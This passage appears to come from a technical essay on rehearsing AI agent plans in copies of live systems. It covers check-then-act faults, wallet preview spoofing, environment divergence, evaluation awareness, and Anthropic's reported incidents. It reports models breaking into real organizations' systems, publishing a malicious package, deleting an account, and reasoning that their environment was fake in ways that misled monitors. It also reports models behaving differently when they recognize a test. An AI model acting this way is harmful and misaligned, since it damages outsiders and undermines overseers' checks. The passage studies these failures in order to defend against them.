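In this case the third step finds 4,000 matches and stops the plan. Deleting by identifier alone would have saved the imported accounts. The version numbers protect a customer on the list who has started using her account again since two o'clock. Chen and colleagues' Cordon checks files in a similar way, committing local changes only if they still match the list it made beforehand.

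Strict checks suit small plans better than large ones. If each account has a one-in-1,000 chance of changing during the half hour of review, a plan for 40 accounts will fail the check about 4% of the time, and a plan for 4,000 will fail about 98% of the time. For the larger plan, the company would have to stop other changes during the review or check only the fields that matter.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it by what an action refers to. If a is the action, s_c the state at the check and s_u the state at use, the fault occurs when

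Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Bind(a, s) is whatever the action applies to in state s. Here it was 40 accounts at the check and 4,000 at use.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study this fault in agents. They took 66 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark that need at least two tool calls, and judged by hand that 56 could go wrong if something changed between reading and acting. Nobody attacked the agent, so these are only possible failures. They then tried three defenses. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected 14% of the vulnerable plans the agent actually made. Fusing two calls into one worked best, and in tests on a simulated Slack workspace it cut the average gap between reading and acting from 1.7 seconds to 0.07.

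With all three defenses, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The 12% seems to cover only the faults the monitor recognized, because 14% of 55 is also about eight. The shorter gap is more convincing, but it doesn't help much when a person reviews the rehearsal, because the gap then lasts minutes or hours.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents that use web browsers, and every one failed at least one kind of test. In one test, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 while the agent was deciding and $700 by the time it clicked. Agents that identify a button by its place in the page's code often still clicked the right one when the layout moved. That didn't help when the price changed, because they still clicked the button after the price had risen above the limit.

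The researchers' remedy is to monitor the page while the agent plans and cancel the action if anything relevant has changed, which shortens the gap from seconds to about a tenth of a second. This could cancel too many actions on pages that update constantly, and it can't detect a price that has changed on the shop's computers but not yet on the page. An order with a $600 maximum would handle that case, if the shop accepted such orders.

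*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, found only these two papers on the fault, so there is little evidence yet about how often it causes damage in ordinary work.

### Outsiders who don't take part

Cryptocurrency wallets show how a rehearsal can fail even when the copy is nearly perfect. A wallet is a program that holds the keys to a user's money and signs transactions with them. Before signing, many wallets simulate the transaction and show the user how her balance would change. The simulation can be accurate because the ledger is public and the programs that run on it follow fixed rules.

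ScamSniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a user who lost 143.45 ether, worth about $460,000, even though the wallet had previewed the transaction. The preview showed the user receiving a tiny payment. The other party then changed the state the transaction depended on. The user signed about 30 seconds later, and the real transaction emptied the wallet. The preview was probably correct when the wallet made it.

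ScamSniffer, which sells protection against such fraud, recommends that wallets rerun the simulation before important steps and warn users when a result is old. This helps against accidental changes, but an opponent who controls part of the state can wait until after the last simulation to change it. A condition inside the transaction would be safer, such as one that cancels it if the balance would fall by more than a stated amount. Like the version numbers in the deletion example, the condition is checked at the moment of commit.

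Most outsiders aren't hostile, but they are still hard to simulate. Suppose an agent plans to ask a supplier for a discount and then pay the invoice. In the rehearsal, a language model plays the supplier, much as ToolEmu's model plays the tools, and agrees to 10%. The real supplier may refuse, ask a question or forward the email to a competitor. The payment may also trigger systems the deployer doesn't know about, such as a fraud check that freezes the company's account.

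The rehearsal can still show what the email says and who will receive it. A sensible harness would end each rehearsal when the plan needs a reply from outside, and start a new one when the real reply arrives. This is slower, but it keeps the agent from planning further steps around a reply that a model made up.

### When the copy sends the plan down another path

A plan often contains choices that depend on what the agent finds, so a small difference between the copy and the live system can lead to different actions. Suppose a script changes 500 records a second. On a copy with 10,000 records, it finishes in 20 seconds. On the live database, with two million, it needs more than an hour, but the harness times out after ten minutes. The agent then has to respond to a failure that didn't occur in the rehearsal, and it may start the script again while the first run is still in progress.

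Permissions can have the same effect. If the copy blocks a deletion that the real system would allow, the agent may choose a harmless alternative in the rehearsal but go through with the deletion in the real run. A missing secret can also change what the agent does. The PocketOS agent's trouble began when it hit a credentials problem in a test version of the product and tried to solve it with a more powerful key.

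If a deployer puts real secrets in the copy, such as a working payment key, the copy can make real payments. The deployer has to accept a safe copy that differs from the real system, accept a faithful one that can do damage, or get test credentials from each outside service.

Cordon makes compromises of this kind to keep copying quick. It leaves out some folders, including Git's history and installed JavaScript libraries, so a script that consults the project's history could behave differently in the copy. But Cordon commits the changes the script made in the copy instead of running the script again on the real files. The user therefore gets the same changes that passed the check, though they may still be wrong.

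This is a good reason to commit the results of a rehearsal where possible instead of running the plan again. The plan usually does have to run again when it involves databases or outside services. The harness could then compare the real tool calls and results with those from the rehearsal, and pause at the first important difference.

### Whether the agent acts the same in a test

Language models can often distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models as they processed both kinds of prompt. A simple statistical classifier could separate the two in every model, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models therefore contain information that distinguishes the prompts, but it may not affect their behavior.

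Some models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarizes evidence from tests for covert actions, which a model hides from its users. Models took fewer of these actions when they reasoned explicitly about being evaluated, and removing that reasoning could increase the number. Such a model could pass a rehearsal and then cause harm in the real run. The effect differs in size and even direction between models, according to research cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), and a model may act more safely in a test without mentioning that it has noticed the test.

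Anthropic found the opposite pattern in simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. In 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Every harmful run included a statement that something was fake. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but treated the people or companies as bots or actors.

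We can infer little about ordinary work from these rates, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behavior. The models were also right that the environment was fake. Rehearsal gives false reassurance when an agent is more careful in tests than in real use, while more reckless behavior in tests mostly causes false alarms, as long as the test is cut off from the outside world.

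More realistic tests reduce the difference. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured in three ways how often GPT-5.2 detected or reasoned about evaluation. In simulated deployments, each rate was within 2.6 times the rate in real use, while the rates in traditional handmade tests were substantially higher.

Another advantage of rehearsing a user's own task is that the task is real, so only the environment can reveal to the agent that it is in a rehearsal. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes these environmental clues from clues in the task, such as an implausibly high-stakes situation.

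The difference between a rehearsal and the real run matters less if the model doesn't have to decide anything again. When a plan needs no new information, the harness can save the rehearsed tool calls, check that the state hasn't changed, and then run the calls exactly as saved.

### Three incidents at Anthropic

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but part of what they could reach was real. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, six of which involved break-ins. Anthropic began the review after OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face.

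An outside partner, Irregular, had built all the exercises involved. Claude had to break into a machine at an invented company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompt said that the environment was a simulation and that Claude had no internet access. The company was simulated, but the machines were connected to the internet, so Claude could reach real systems outside the simulation. The prompt also didn't say which systems were off limits.

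Four of the runs used Claude Opus 4.7. The invented company shared its name with a real one, and after failing to solve the exercise as intended, Claude found the real company online. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In one run it also deleted a user's account. In all four runs it recognized that the system was real, but this never made it stop.

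Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay." It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the systems was 2026.

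The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours, as configured. The model tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that the internet was a complete replica. It then broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it recognized that the company was real.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had taken the prompt to be true. In September it withdrew much of that judgment. It now describes the models as reckless and their reasoning as biased toward conclusions that let them continue. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken its own target by accident and repeatedly tried to abandon the task, but the command for giving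 up didn't work, and it then entered an outsider's system.

The best evidence for bias is that Mythos 5 judged 79% of its tool results to be from real systems when shown them one at a time, without the rest of the run. During the run, it had clearly said so after only 1 in 100 of its actions. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because the isolated results came without the assurance that there was no internet, which could affect how it read ambiguous signs. But a simple false belief doesn't easily explain why its answers to follow-up questions contradicted one another, or why it was more willing to admit possible harm when told that nobody outside would read its reply.

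The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the problem to the supply chain for evaluations, since one partner built all four evaluations. That is a fair account of how the models reached real systems, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognizing that a system was real.

### Telling an agent that its actions don't count

Anthropic's later experiments suggest that such a statement can strongly affect a model's behavior. In replays of the internal model's run from the moment it had recognized the real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the environment was real, the model backed off every time. It never did when the inserted statement was that the environment was simulated. Inserting words into a model's reasoning is a stronger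 intervention than writing them in a prompt, so a prompt might have less effect.

At one decision point, stronger hints that the target was real increased how often Mythos 5 said it might be, from about 11% to 88% of replays, but it took the action about as often as before. When it was told outright, in a single line, that the host was on the public internet, it stopped trying that route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

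An agent's claim that nothing is real can also mislead the checker. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning misled it in this way. The same monitor flagged about half when it wasn't shown that reasoning. Auto mode's action classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that run looked much like an ordinary exercise. Checkers should therefore judge a rehearsal's effects without relying on the agent's opinion of whether they matter.

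Telling an agent that it is in a rehearsal may make the rehearsal a poorer guide to the real run. If the agent is told this during the real run, it may treat real state as carelessly as it would an imitation. Telling it that the run is real isn't reliable either. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models told they were in deployment still put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15% to 55%. It seems best to give the agent the same instructions in both runs, without saying which one it is in.

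Those instructions should specify which systems the agent may touch. Anthropic thinks this would probably have prevented the incidents. Opus 4.7 ended its attack after a clear notice that access was forbidden, while further evidence that the company was real made no difference. But instructions become less effective over later turns. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier.

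The agent also needs a way to give up. When Anthropic told the internal model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. These measures don't replace a block on outbound network traffic, which would have kept all four models away from real systems whatever they believed.

### Which actions rehearse well

An action rehearses well when the deployer can copy everything that determines its effect and can tie the commit to what the rehearsal found.

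| Action | What a rehearsal can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Editing project files | The exact changes, if the harness commits them from the copy | What other programs later do with the files |
| Deleting database records | Which records will go, if the approval names them | Whether somebody still needs them |
| Moving a whole database | Mistakes in the plan, if the copy is complete and has the same permissions | Delays under real load |
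| Buying at a changing price | The item and the most it can cost, if the order states a limit | Whether the seller will accept the order |
| Sending an email | The wording and the recipients | The reply, and what people do because of it |
| Changing another company's system without a test account | What the agent intends to do | Nearly everything else |

Deployers can move some work up the table by leaving the final step to a person. An agent that drafts 50 emails for a person to send has only edited files, so a rehearsal can show exactly what it wrote.
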